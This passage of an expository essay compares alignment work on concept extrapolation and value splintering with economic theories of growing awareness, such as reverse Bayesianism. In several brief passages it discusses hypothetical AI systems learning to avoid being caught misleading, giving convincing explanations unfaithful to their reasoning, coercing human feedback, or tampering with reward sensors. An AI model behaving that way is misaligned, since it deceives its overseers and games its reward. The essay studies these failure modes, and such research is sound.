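3. In those situations, the possible extensions of a concept differ greatly in value.
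4. Other safety methods also rely on concepts that splinter.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, supports the first premise with a philosophical argument. Someone may pick one answer over another out of deep moral commitment, whim, social conformity or misunderstanding, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that recording more choices cannot settle what people ought to choose.

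More varied training can settle some ambiguities, however. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin is normally at the far right of each level, so an agent can learn to go right instead of getting the coin. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it then went for coins anywhere in the level. This small amount of variety was enough, but the researchers knew that the coin's position was the feature to vary.

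A deeper objection is that learning systems may converge on natural concepts without anyone labelling every case. On this view, "human values" is a simpler concept than the details of how engineers collected the data, so a system that favours simple explanations will find it. Armstrong has some sympathy for this. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that a system with a good world model could easily connect videos of happy people to actual happy people.

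Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, is more doubtful. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he compares the rules "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so he sees no reason to think the honest rule is simpler. He expects a system to learn the dishonest one first, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. If systems converge on natural concepts, the right candidate would therefore be easier to find, but a system might not adopt it.

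### Leaving the training range

Spizzirri argues that AI systems change the meaning of the concepts in their own goals. Suppose designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If the system then becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't match its internal processing, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful, a distinction the designers previously had no reason to make.

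*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that an AI system's motivations only need to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the system actually receives, and don't need human-like concepts to do so. Armstrong similarly concedes that nobody has to work out the ethics of a willing slave race if nobody creates one. The disagreement is over how strange those inputs will be. Byrnes expects AI systems to need unfamiliar strategies to compete with rogue ones, which would rule out keeping them to familiar behaviour. Spizzirri thinks fixed values are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. The second premise is therefore much stronger for autonomous systems than for such tools.

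### How much the choice matters

One of Armstrong's commenters proposed tying rewards to sensor readings. That would still be a choice between extensions, made in advance, and it would be the wrong choice if the system could tamper with its sensors.

Rohin Shah challenged the third premise in an exchange with Armstrong. He thought failures caused by ignorance of human values were mostly unlikely, unimportant or avoidable by deferring to people. Armstrong asked what a system should do if its actions would determine which of two advanced AI designs people deployed, and both would take the world into unknown territory. Shah said the system should explain the options and ask. If people's answer depended on the order of the questions, the system should ask how they wanted to be asked. If that failed too, it could choose at random or take an average.

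This is good advice when the remaining options are about equally good, but Armstrong worries that some of them may be disastrous. Still, Shah's answer shows that a system can do a lot without a complete theory of human values, provided people are available to answer its questions and it does not steer their answers.

### Other methods and the risk of explaining everything

The fourth premise is meant to show that designers can't avoid extrapolation by choosing a different safety method. Impact measures, for example, penalize an AI system for large side effects. One of them, attainable utility preservation, discourages changes in the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Armstrong accepts that this limits power and side effects in typical situations, but argues that it fails to do so in more general ones. Whether an effect counts as large also depends on human values. A system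 might slightly disturb the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison, but nobody would want the system to do that to correct the orbits.

Another of Armstrong's examples is wireheading, in which a system manipulates the measurement of its reward. Franklin and colleagues describe a system rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings, which track the actual concentration only until the system interferes with the sensors. Armstrong gives a 40 per cent chance that somebody can find a formula that defines wireheading without referring much to values. If someone did, designers could exclude wireheading directly, which would weaken the fourth premise for wireheading.

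An account that covers impact measures, wireheading and almost everything else in AI safety may be too broad to guide anyone. Armstrong himself warned that "cure-alls cure nothing". A commenter on the 2022 definitions asked how splintering differed from underspecification, the familiar finding that many models fit the same data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Armstrong's best reply is that the general idea leads to a particular procedure that engineers can test. Filan asked whether progress on classifying happy and sad faces would help anyone extend a concept like legal equality. Armstrong said this was a practical question, and that he was using image classifiers to develop a theory, not as a first version of an aligned AI. The account's breadth will count as evidence for it only once methods developed for one problem work on another.

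### From necessary to almost sufficient

Armstrong also thinks that skill at extrapolation, plus some basic information about human values, is almost enough for alignment. Even a system that only makes tea has to know which side effects are acceptable, and he argues that a system that knows this has little left to learn about human preferences.

A commenter answered that working out what an AI system should want is a separate technical problem from making it want that, since a system could have an excellent account of human values and not be motivated by it. The same commenter thought a cautious assistant would need far less knowledge than Armstrong supposed. It could take only actions that it confidently recognized as acceptable, and otherwise do nothing and consult its supervisor. The point about motivation seems to refute the claim that concept extrapolation is sufficient, unless "extrapolation"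 includes getting the system to act on the result. The point about caution is less conclusive, because the concept "acceptable" can splinter too.

### When an AI's desires stop updating

Byrnes uses "concept extrapolation" for the danger, whereas Armstrong uses it for the remedy. Byrnes imagines an AI system built somewhat like a brain, with one learning process that updates its beliefs and another that updates its desires to match a reward function. In people, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes beliefs, while discovering a pleasant new activity creates a new desire.

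If the second process runs for long enough, the system's desires come to match the reward function too well, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, a system rewarded for positive human feedback might force people to give it. Designers could prevent over-sculpting by pausing the updates. In a version he proposed in 2023, they find the concept "human flourishing" inside the system, make it a very strong desire, and then stop other desires from outgrowing it.

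But Byrnes now thinks this leaves the system's desires under-corrected, and he regards concept extrapolation as the main danger of leaving them that way. "Human flourishing" is a bundle of associations that will keep changing as the system learns. Eventually the system will consider an action that fits some of those associations very well and others badly. A person would keep thinking and consult their own moral reactions, but the system might form a preference almost at random, reject every option, or develop new concepts with no desires attached to them.

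He thinks people underestimate this danger because phrases like "human flourishing" partly mean "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they use their whole moral sense to decide, so the concept seems to extend easily. An AI system would lack that moral sense unless its designers had given it something like human social instincts.

Designers might instead choose a concept too precise to splinter. Franklin and colleagues hold that only concepts with a mathematical formulation are that precise. Byrnes knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the system could bring about, be safe to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from rogue AI.

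A commenter replied that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions drawn from human writing and later training. Byrnes had anticipated part of this, arguing that science-fiction cases aren't new to language models because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. The commenter also questioned how much innate instincts explain. They argued that much of modern morality must have come from culture and argument, which an AI system can learn from too, because for most of history people saw slaves suffer every day and few objected. This weakens Byrnes's contrast between humans and machines, but it doesn't show that a system would extend what it learned in a way people would endorse. Byrnes himself expects blatant failures, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

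## Growing awareness in economic theory

Armstrong and Byrnes worry about what goals a system will have once its concepts change. Economists have mostly asked what a person should believe after discovering a possibility she had never thought of. They have been able to prove their answers by assuming that her tastes stay fixed and that she reasons perfectly.

### Why one list of states is not enough

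A standard model of knowledge has a single set of states, and an agent knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Bart Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything, given three assumptions: someone who is unaware of an event does not know that she does not know it, can never know that she is unaware of it, and is unaware of her own unawareness. Suppose a conservationist is unaware that the moth might eat native plants. By the third assumption, she is also unaware that she is unaware of this, so by the first, she does not know that she does not know she is unaware. But by the second, nobody can ever know that she is unaware of something, so "she does not know that she is unaware" is true in every state. An agent in a standard model knows whatever is true in every state, so the conservationist does know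 that she does not know she is unaware, which is a contradiction. Holliday shows that slightly weakening one of the assumptions avoids the result.

In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper replaced the single set of states with several. Their model, which Schipper summarizes, orders these state spaces by how much each can express. A poor space might have two states, in which the moth eats the prickly pear or doesn't. A richer space has four, because it also distinguishes whether the moth eats native plants. Each rich state projects onto a poor one, which omits whatever the poor space cannot express. The spaces form a lattice, meaning any two have a smallest space that can express everything in both and a largest one that expresses only what they share. A conservationist who has never thought about native plants considers only poor states possible, even though the true state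 is a rich one. In the poor states, neither "the moth eats native plants" nor its negation holds. She knows a statement that is true in every state only if she has the vocabulary for it, so the last step of the 1998 proof fails.

### Building states from acts and outcomes

A lattice shows what an agent is aware of but not how her beliefs should change when she becomes aware of more. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010, in print 2013). They construct states from the acts an agent thinks she could perform and the outcomes she thinks could result. Each state assigns to every act the one outcome that would follow if she performed it.

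If the conservationist can release the moth or keep uprooting, and the pear can end up eradicated or thriving, there are four states.

| Act | Both work | Only uprooting works | Only the moth works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Eradicated | Thriving | Eradicated | Thriving |
| Keep uprooting | Eradicated | Eradicated | Thriving | Thriving |

Now suppose she hears of a herbicide. Three acts and two outcomes give 2³ = 8 states. This is state refinement, because each old state has split in two, according to whether the herbicide would work, and nothing lies outside the old states. If she instead realises that native plants might be destroyed, she has two acts and three outcomes, which give 3² = 9 states. Four of these are the old ones. In the other five, at least one act leads to the new outcome. This is expansion, because the new states lie outside all the old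 ones.

Karni and Vierø give historical examples of new outcomes and new acts. When Columbus set out for India, he could consider drowning, turning back or arriving, but not discovering a new continent, which was a new outcome. Option trading was a new act with familiar outcomes, since people already knew about gaining and losing money.

Karni and Vierø also cover a change in which the agent discovers no new acts or outcomes, but learns that an act can lead to an outcome she was certain it could not. Their example is the French hospitals in Panama, where doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. In the formal model, the doctors had the relevant states in mind and gave them a probability of zero. That isn't unawareness in the sense used so far, and it doesn't fit the example well, since Karni and Vierø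 write that the French "did not conceive" that their actions spread the disease. But the case does need a new rule, because ordinary Bayesian updating only rescales the probabilities of the states it keeps, so it can never raise a probability from zero.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's rule is that growing awareness leaves the relative probabilities of the old states unchanged. Write π for the agent's old probabilities. When a new outcome leads to expansion, her new probabilities π* satisfy

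π(s) / π(t) = π*(s) / π*(t)

for any two old states s and t that she considered possible. When a new act leads to state refinement, the old states no longer exist as single states, so the rule applies to the sets they have split into. If E(s) is the set of new states that s has become, her new probabilities π′ satisfy

π(s) / π(t) = π′(E(s)) / π′(E(t)).

In a refinement, the sets E(s) together cover everything she now considers possible, so their probabilities must add up to one, as the old probabilities did. Since the ratios are also unchanged, each set has the same probability as the state it came from. In an expansion, some probability must shift from the old states to the new ones, and each old state loses the same fraction.

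| | Both work | Only uprooting works | Only the moth works | Neither works | New states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| After a third act | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| After a third outcome | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

In the last row the conservationist gives the new states a total probability of 0.2, so she multiplies every old probability by 0.8. "Only the moth works" remains twice as probable as "both work". The rule gets its name because it reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which would discard the new states and return her to the first row if she later learned that native plants were safe after all.

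Her choice can still change. Let eradication have a utility of 100 and a thriving pear a utility of 0. At first, releasing the moth has an expected utility of 60 and uprooting has 30. Now suppose that the destruction of native plants has a utility of −200, that only the moth can cause it, and that uprooting would eradicate the pear in new states with a total probability of 0.06. The expected utility of releasing the moth falls to 48 − 40 = 8, while that of uprooting remains 30. She switches to uprooting, although she values the old outcomes as before and has kept the relative probabilities of the old states.

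An axiom called invariant risk preferences keeps her tastes fixed. It requires her to rank lotteries (gambles with known odds, such as a 60 per cent chance of eradication) over the old outcomes in the same way before and after the discovery. Such rankings determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. Apart from these, the new utility function must agree with the old one on the old outcomes. The axiom does not limit the utility of the new outcome.

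A further axiom, awareness consistency, produces the rule for expansion. If two acts have the same results as each other in every new state, the axiom requires the agent to rank them as she ranked their old versions. Since the acts differ only in the old states, their ranking depends only on her new probabilities for those states. It must match the old ranking for every such pair of acts, and in expected utility theory a full set of rankings fits only one set of probabilities. So her new probabilities for the old states, scaled up to add to one, must equal her old probabilities. A similar axiom, projection consistency, gives the corresponding rule when the agent discovers a new act.

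None of this determines how much probability the new states should get. The conservationist could have given them 0.01 or 0.9. Karni and Vierø answer that Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but the rule still does not help an agent who has just discovered a danger decide how seriously to take it.

### When an outcome splits

In Karni and Vierø's model, an agent can discover new outcomes but cannot divide old ones. The moth example shows how restrictive this is. The conservationist treated the destruction of native plants as a new outcome alongside the other two. But she would previously have counted a world with neither the pear nor the native plants as "pear eradicated". She could therefore have used outcome refinement, splitting that outcome into eradication with native plants intact and eradication with native plants destroyed.

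*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) distinguishes two ways in which an agent's awareness can fall short. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may never think of a tsunami, so his states are not exhaustive. Or he may think of a tsunami without distinguishing the directions it could come from, so his states are not fine. Outcomes can fall short in the same two ways. In the model, the agent's sets of states and outcomes change from one context to another, and an observer with complete concepts describes each state or outcome as a set of finer ones.

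Dietrich adapts Savage's axioms to this setting and proves that an agent satisfies them exactly when she maximizes expected utility in every context and revises her utilities and probabilities by three rules:

- The utilities of outcomes that she conceives of in both contexts keep their relative spacing. Only the zero point and the unit can change.
- The probabilities of events that she conceives of in both contexts change in proportion.
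- Enough of the observer's events, including some of arbitrarily small probability, have the same probability for her in every context.

The last rule replaces Savage's requirement of infinitely many states. Dietrich's agent may have only a few states in mind, as long as she could add details such as the results of coin tosses to them when needed and would give those results stable probabilities.

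Suppose the conservationist assigns utilities of 100 to "pear eradicated", 50 to "pear halved", 0 to "pear thriving" and −10 to "pear thriving, money wasted". She then splits "pear eradicated" according to what happens to the native plants. Under the rule for utilities, the drop from "pear halved" to "pear thriving" must remain five times the drop from "pear thriving" to "pear thriving, money wasted", but the utilities of the two new outcomes are unconstrained. She could give 100 to eradication with native plants intact and −200 to eradication with them destroyed, or the other way round. She could also value both below −10, although she valued the undivided outcome highest.

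Dietrich recognizes this last possibility as a form of inconsistency. His stronger "classical" condition excludes it by requiring the utility of a coarse outcome to be a weighted average of the utilities of its parts, with weights from a fixed probability distribution over the observer's outcomes. If the intact case has weight 0.9 and utility 100, and the destroyed case has weight 0.1 and utility −200, the undivided outcome must have had a utility of 90 − 20 = 70. But utilities of 80 and −20 would also average to 70, so even the classical condition would not determine how she should value the parts. Dietrich doubts that real agents meet this condition. To average over the parts, an agent would have to weigh distinctions that she is supposedly unable to draw, and he asks why someone who could do that would not have the finer concepts.

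Like reverse Bayesianism, Dietrich's rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of events that survive a change of awareness. Unlike Karni and Vierø's model, it does not require a state that splits to pass on its whole probability to its parts. In his example, someone thinks war between two countries is likely while she treats "war" as a single possibility. She then divides it into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, finds each implausible, and concludes that war is unlikely. Psychologists have observed this effect when they vary how much detail they use to describe an event. Dietrich's axioms permit it, although he also states a stronger rule that would forbid it.

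In Karni and Vierø's theory, only probabilities need to be revised, while Dietrich finds that utilities sometimes have to change as well. Rescaling can make the utilities in one context match those in a second, and those in the second match those in a third, but the utilities in the third may still not match those in the first. No single utility function then covers all three contexts, even though each pair obeys Dietrich's rule.

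### When the discovery is also evidence

People often learn a new concept and a new fact together. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) gives the example of a patient who knows he has one of three diseases. He assigns a probability of 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to diseases B and C. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. He can't use ordinary updating, because he never assigned a probability to "A, B or C1".

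Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, treats the change as if it had two steps. The patient first extends his old probabilities to the new distinctions without altering them, then updates on the evidence as usual. If he divides C's probability evenly between C1 and C2, the probabilities of A, B, C1 and C2 are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Removing C2 leaves a total of 7/8, and dividing by that gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

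The result depends on how he divides C. The probability of A would rise to nearly 2/3 if he thought almost all cases of C were C2, and stay near 1/2 if he thought almost none were. In either case, A must remain twice as probable as B, because the evidence excludes no part of either, and the probability of C cannot rise. Piermont shows that conditions of this kind are equivalent to extended Bayesianism whenever the old probabilities do not rule out the evidence. If the evidence excludes no part of two events, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If it excludes part of only one, the other can become more probable relative to it, but not less. An event that had zero probability still has zero probability.

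The patient's insurance choices are constrained in the same way. If he preferred cover against C to cover against A, the call could reverse that preference. But if he preferred joint cover against A and B to cover against C, the call gives him no reason to change his mind.

These restrictions disappear when the evidence rules out part, but not all, of each old possibility. Suppose the doctor instead explains that each of the three diseases has a hereditary and a non-hereditary form, and that the patient's is hereditary. The patient had no opinion about how common the hereditary form of each disease was, so A could now be more or less probable relative to B by any amount. Only probabilities of zero must stay the same. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift and considers it an advantage that the rule allows radical changes of belief here. This freedom also means that the rule constrains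 an agent least when her new concepts are least related to her old ones.

### Counterexamples

Philosophers have tested reverse Bayesianism on everyday cases. In Anna Mahtani's example, a guest is staying in a flat where, as far as she knows, only Bob and his landlord live. She hears somebody singing in the shower and wonders who it is. Then she realizes that there may be another tenant. Until now, she has treated "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" as equivalent. If both claims have to keep their old probability relative to "the singer is the landlord", the probability that the singer is the other tenant must be zero.

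A defender of the rule can reply that it applies to sets of old states, not to sentences. The guest had one old state in which the singer was not the landlord, and she has to decide whether the other tenant belongs in it. Suppose she thought Bob and the landlord equally likely, and now gives the other tenant a probability of 0.2.

| How she classifies the discovery | Landlord | Bob | Other tenant |
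|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion: the old state was "Bob is singing" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Refinement: the old state was "a tenant is singing" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both rows satisfy Karni and Vierø's formulas. Which is better depends on why she gave the landlord a probability of one half. If she had two suspects and no reason to favour either, she should lower the probability of both when she learns of a third. If she knew that the landlord sings in the shower every other morning, the number of tenants is irrelevant and his probability should stay at one half. The reply removes the contradiction, but the formulas use only her probabilities, not her reasons for them, so they cannot determine which row she should use.

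Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, which he had not thought of. He now considers an affair less likely, even relative to the possibility that they are just friends.

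The same reply works here. Suppose he gave an affair a probability of 0.9 and friendship 0.1. If "friendship" meant an ordinary visit between friends, he can now give 0.36 to an affair, 0.04 to an ordinary visit and 0.6 to the party. An affair is still nine times as likely as an ordinary visit. Friendship is now more likely than an affair only because the word also covers the party.

It does not work against another of their examples. A man is wondering whether the film at his local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, and whether it will be in French or German. He realises that his enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so the language will probably be easy. Because the man associates easy language with thrillers, he becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. His realisation has only divided the old states more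 finely, without adding any outside them, so by Karni and Vierø's rule the probability of a thriller should not have changed.

Extended Bayesianism allows the man to change his mind if he has only just learned what the owner is like. He would then have evidence about a distinction that cuts across thrillers and comedies, which could change their relative probability. But he may have known the owner for years without realizing that the owner's tastes were relevant to the film. In that case he has not excluded anything he previously thought possible, and Piermont's rule also requires the old probabilities to stay the same. It still seems reasonable for him to change his mind, because a new concept can make old knowledge relevant. The example is therefore a good reason to treat reverse Bayesianism as a default rather than a requirement on every rational agent. An agent can use it when a new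 concept has no bearing on what she already knew about the old possibilities.

### Expecting to be surprised

People who have been surprised before may expect to be surprised again. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to agents who anticipate discoveries that they cannot yet imagine. Such an agent assigns a probability to discovering an unknown outcome, and a utility to outcomes that she cannot describe and that may not exist. In this theory, the conservationist can be wary of releasing an unfamiliar insect before she has any particular harm in mind.

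Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, asks how probable the next surprise should be. He takes his mathematics from biologists and statisticians who estimate how many species remain undiscovered. An agent who cannot name a future discovery can still consider the event that the next thing she meets will be new. Suppose that she has met T objects, of k different kinds, and that kind j has turned up n times. One well-known rule gives

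probability that the next object is new = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

probability that it is of kind j = (n − α) / (T + θ).

The number θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start. The number α, which is at least zero and less than one, reflects how much each novelty leads her to expect further novelty.

For example, a biologist on an unexplored island might catch nine beetles, six of species A and three of species B. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, her probabilities for the next beetle are 0.55 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.2 for a new species. If the tenth beetle belongs to a new species, C, her probabilities become 0.5 for A, about 0.23 for B, about 0.05 for C and about 0.23 for another new species. A is still 2.2 times as probable as B, so she has obeyed reverse Bayesianism. She also has a definite probability for C, which Karni and Vierø's original rule would not have determined. Her probability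 of finding a new species has risen slightly, from 0.2 to about 0.23. If α were zero, that probability would depend only on how many beetles she had caught, and it would have fallen from 0.1 to about 0.09.

Schipper identifies the patterns of choice that correspond to this rule, so an experimenter could in principle work out a person's α and θ from her bets. The rule assumes that the order of observations doesn't matter, so, for instance, meeting a known kind and then a new one is as likely as meeting them in the opposite order. This assumption alone does not guarantee reverse Bayesianism. It suits beetles on an island better than scientific ideas, where one discovery often makes the next possible. The rule also treats discoveries as objects without descriptions. The biologist can use it to estimate how often she will meet a new species, but not whether it will be venomous.

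### How people revise their beliefs

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in two preregistered experiments in which participants encountered events they had not foreseen. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports no systematic deviation from the rule when the changed world still contained elements of the old one. On average, participants kept the relative likelihoods of the possibilities they already knew. Individuals may still have deviated from the rule, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

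An earlier version of the work, *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020), also reported that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way of foreseeing it. Karni and Vierø's later theory allows an agent to set aside some probability for the unimaginable, but these participants apparently did not do so.

The result changed when participants had reason to think the old world might have been replaced altogether, which the researchers call a regime change. Participants then eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a completely different view of the uncertainty they faced. The relative likelihoods that reverse Bayesianism preserves were no longer useful to them. Refinement and expansion both keep the old states in some form, so neither describes a reconceptualization, in which the old concepts have no clear place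 in the new model.

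## Does splintering amount to refinement?

Armstrong's map q and Karni and Vierø's map from fine states to coarse ones both connect an old model with a richer one. If the two maps serve the same purpose, model splintering might be the same thing as awareness growth, and the economists' theorems would apply to it. Nobody seems to have published a translation between the two theories, so the one below is a new proposal. It covers changes in which the old concepts survive in some form, not the replacement of a whole theory.

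### A translation

| Armstrong | Economists | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds: all assignments of values to features | Conceivable states | Close |
| Environments with positive probability | Feasible states | Close |
| The map q from new environments to old ones | The map from fine states to coarse ones | Exact when states split |
| The predictions Q | The agent's probabilities π | Close |
| A reward on features | A utility on outcomes | Loose |

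Karni and Vierø distinguish the states an agent can conceive of from those she considers feasible, meaning those that are not null for her. Armstrong's worlds resemble the conceivable states, since they include every combination of feature values. But his set E, which contains the environments where the model is supposed to work, has no counterpart in economics. An economist's agent assigns a probability, possibly zero, to every state she can conceive of. Newtonian mechanics can describe a spaceship travelling at nearly the speed of light, but the ship is outside E, so the model makes no prediction about it.

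The two theories match most closely in how they map old states to new ones. When an agent discovers a new act, each old state s becomes a set of new states E(s), which Armstrong writes as q⁻¹(e). When the agent discovers a new outcome, some new states have no old counterpart. Armstrong allows for this too, because q need not be defined for every new environment.

His companion post, *Technical model refinement formalism*, lists several types of refinement, two of which satisfy reverse Bayesianism by definition. One adds features while keeping the probabilities of the old environments, as when physicists added electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics. This is the economists' rule for state refinement. The other keeps the features and the predictions about the old environments but adds new environments, as when a system moves from training to a wider test. If these predictions are conditional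 probabilities, as in Armstrong's main definition, the old environments keep their relative probabilities, which is the economists' rule for expansion.

Rewards and utilities match least well. Decision theorists separate states from outcomes, while an environment in Armstrong's sense contains both.

### Colour and shape in both theories

Suppose an agent's model describes objects only by colour, and she thinks the next object will be red with probability 0.4 and blue with probability 0.6. In Karni and Vierø's terms, she has one act, betting on red, and two outcomes, winning and losing, which give two states. She then discovers that she can also bet on cubes, and two acts with two outcomes give four states.

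| Object | Old state | New probability | Count red objects | Count cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | Red | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Red egg | Red | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue cube | Blue | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue egg | Blue | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

The red objects still have a total probability of 0.4 and the blue ones 0.6, so the agent has obeyed reverse Bayesianism. In Armstrong's terms, q discards the shape, and the new model gives each colour the same probability as the old one. The change is therefore a refinement in both theories. It is also what de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, calls orthogonal awareness growth, in which the new claims are logically independent of the old ones. For example, someone wondering whether a wrapped book is a novel or poetry might realise that it could be a paperback or a hardback.

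Logically independent features can still be strongly correlated. In this example, a cube has a probability of 0.35/0.38, or about 0.92, of being red, while an egg has a probability of only 0.08. Armstrong's list has a separate type for new features that carry no information about the old ones, such as a mild rotation added to a model of planets that never collide. If shape carried no information about colour, about a quarter of all objects would be red eggs, and anyone collecting examples would soon notice that colour and shape were separate features.

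Suppose engineers train a robot to collect objects, and every labelled example is a red cube, worth 1, or a blue egg, worth 0. A reward for red objects and a reward for cubes both fit these labels. For a randomly drawn object, the two rewards have expected values of 0.40 and 0.38, and they differ on only 8 per cent of objects. But if the robot can choose between a red egg and a blue cube, the first reward is higher for the egg and the second is higher for the cube. The probabilities in the table are the same whichever reward is right. Reverse Bayesianism is satisfied, but it does not determine whether the red egg or the blue cube has the value that "red" used to have.

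The rule also depends on how the agent classifies the new objects. Suppose that by "red" and "blue" she had meant only the familiar red cubes and blue eggs. The other two objects would then lie outside her old states, and the change would be an expansion. Her odds of red to blue would have fallen from 0.67 to about 0.61 (0.35/0.57), which breaks the rule. To obey it while leaving 0.08 for the new objects, she would have to give red cubes a probability of 0.368 and blue eggs 0.552.

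Economists take this classification as given, but splintering happens when the classification is hard to make. The companion post says that a feature splinters when there is no single natural way to extend q to all the new environments. The guest who heard singing in the shower had the same difficulty with her beliefs, because she had to decide whether the other tenant belonged in one of her old states. But resolving the difficulty for beliefs doesn't resolve it for values, since the robot could group red eggs with other red objects when predicting what it will find and still collect only cubes.

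De Canson argues that expansion is also a kind of refinement. In her example, a person who has never heard of short stories thinks her wrapped book may be a novel or poetry. Orthodox Bayesianism, as de Canson defines it, requires this person to have a probability for "neither a novel nor poetry". When she learns about short stories, this catch-all divides into "short stories" and "something else still". Critics object that there is no sensible way to assign a probability to a catch-all. De Canson replies that many ordinary claims are just as hard to weigh against the evidence, and that formally "neither a novel nor poetry" is no different from "it will not rain".

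If de Canson is right, an agent who knew only red cubes and blue eggs should have given some probability, say 0.08, to "something else", which later divided into red eggs and blue cubes. All awareness growth would then be refinement, including any that splinters a value. But her argument is about beliefs. Even if the agent had assigned a utility to "something else", the agent could not infer from it whether to prefer the red egg or the blue cube.

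### When a refinement corrects the old probabilities

Armstrong requires a refinement to be at least as good as the old model, so it can change the old probabilities. Suppose the old model puts the odds of red to blue at 2:3, but half of all objects are in fact red. A new model gives red cubes 0.44, red eggs 0.06, blue eggs 0.47 and blue cubes 0.03. It is more accurate about colour, so Armstrong counts it as a refinement. Reverse Bayesianism forbids the change because it moves the odds of red to blue from 2:3 to 1:1.

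Some of this conflict disappears if the agent first adds the concept of shape and then corrects her probabilities. Reverse Bayesianism then applies only to the first step. Piermont's extended Bayesianism allows the correction if it comes from evidence. For example, the agent could divide the old 0.6 for blue into 0.4 for eggs and 0.2 for cubes, and then learn that the next object is not a blue cube. The probability of red would rise from 0.4 to 0.4/0.8, or one half. Piermont's rule permits this because the evidence rules out part of "blue" and no part of "red".

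Other corrections don't fit this pattern. Armstrong's list includes refinements that change only the predictions, and his example is using the sine of an angle, instead of the angle itself, to calculate how light bends. Suppose light enters glass with a refractive index of 1.5 at 60 degrees from the perpendicular. A law that divides the angle by 1.5 predicts that it will continue at 40 degrees, while the correct law, which divides the sine, predicts about 35. Someone can move from the first law to the second without gaining any new concept of light or angles, but if she was certain of the first, she gave 35 degrees a probability of zero, and extended Bayesianism cannot raise it.

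Karni and Vierø give an example of this kind. According to Newtonian mechanics, light from a flashlight moving forwards should travel faster than light from a stationary one. Physicists discovered that both travel at the same speed, a result they could conceive of but had believed impossible. Karni and Vierø class this as a change in the set of feasible states and distinguish it from growing awareness. Their rule for such discoveries gives the formerly impossible state some probability, taken proportionally from the other states. Ordinary updating can then eliminate the states that the discovery has ruled out.

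The two theories still use different standards. An agent who has just discovered shape can check at once that she has kept her old odds, but she needs data to know whether her new probabilities are better. Armstrong's standard has an advantage in cases like that of the man at the cinema, who realised that the language of the film mattered and became more confident that it was a thriller. Reverse Bayesianism rules out his new probabilities, while Armstrong's standard allows them if they are more accurate, though it would do so even if he had made a lucky guess.

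This disagreement has little to do with values. The robot's reward was ambiguous even though the old odds stayed the same, and a better law for how light bends need not make any reward ambiguous.

### Splitting states and splitting outcomes

Karni and Vierø prove that an agent who satisfies their axioms can keep the same utility function after discovering a new act. The discovery splits existing states into finer ones, but utility is assigned to outcomes. Someone who bets on red gets the same prize whether the next object is a red cube or a red egg, so learning about shape gives her no reason to revalue the prize.

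For a collector who wants the objects themselves, "having a red object" was an outcome, and it now divides into having a red cube and having a red egg. She has gained the same concept as the gambler and may have the same probabilities, but she also has to decide how much she values each new outcome. Value splintering therefore resembles outcome refinement much more than state refinement.

Armstrong takes a historical example, honour, and imagines that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase it. Many people in honour cultures would have thought of honour as a single, well-defined thing, but it has since divided into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and more. The goal of increasing honour doesn't determine whether the AI should prefer an honest person with a bad reputation or a dishonest one with a good reputation.

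Dietrich's theory covers such splits, but even his "classical" condition, which makes the utility of a coarse outcome an average over its parts, doesn't resolve the collector's problem. Suppose she would value every cube at 1 and every egg at 0 once she could tell them apart. With the probabilities in the table as weights, "red object" then had a utility of 0.35/0.4, or 0.875, and "blue object" had 0.03/0.6, or 0.05. If she would value colour instead, the two utilities were 1 and 0, so she preferred red objects in both cases. Because the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, no choice between red and blue objects, or between gambles on them, could have shown whether she would value shape or colour.

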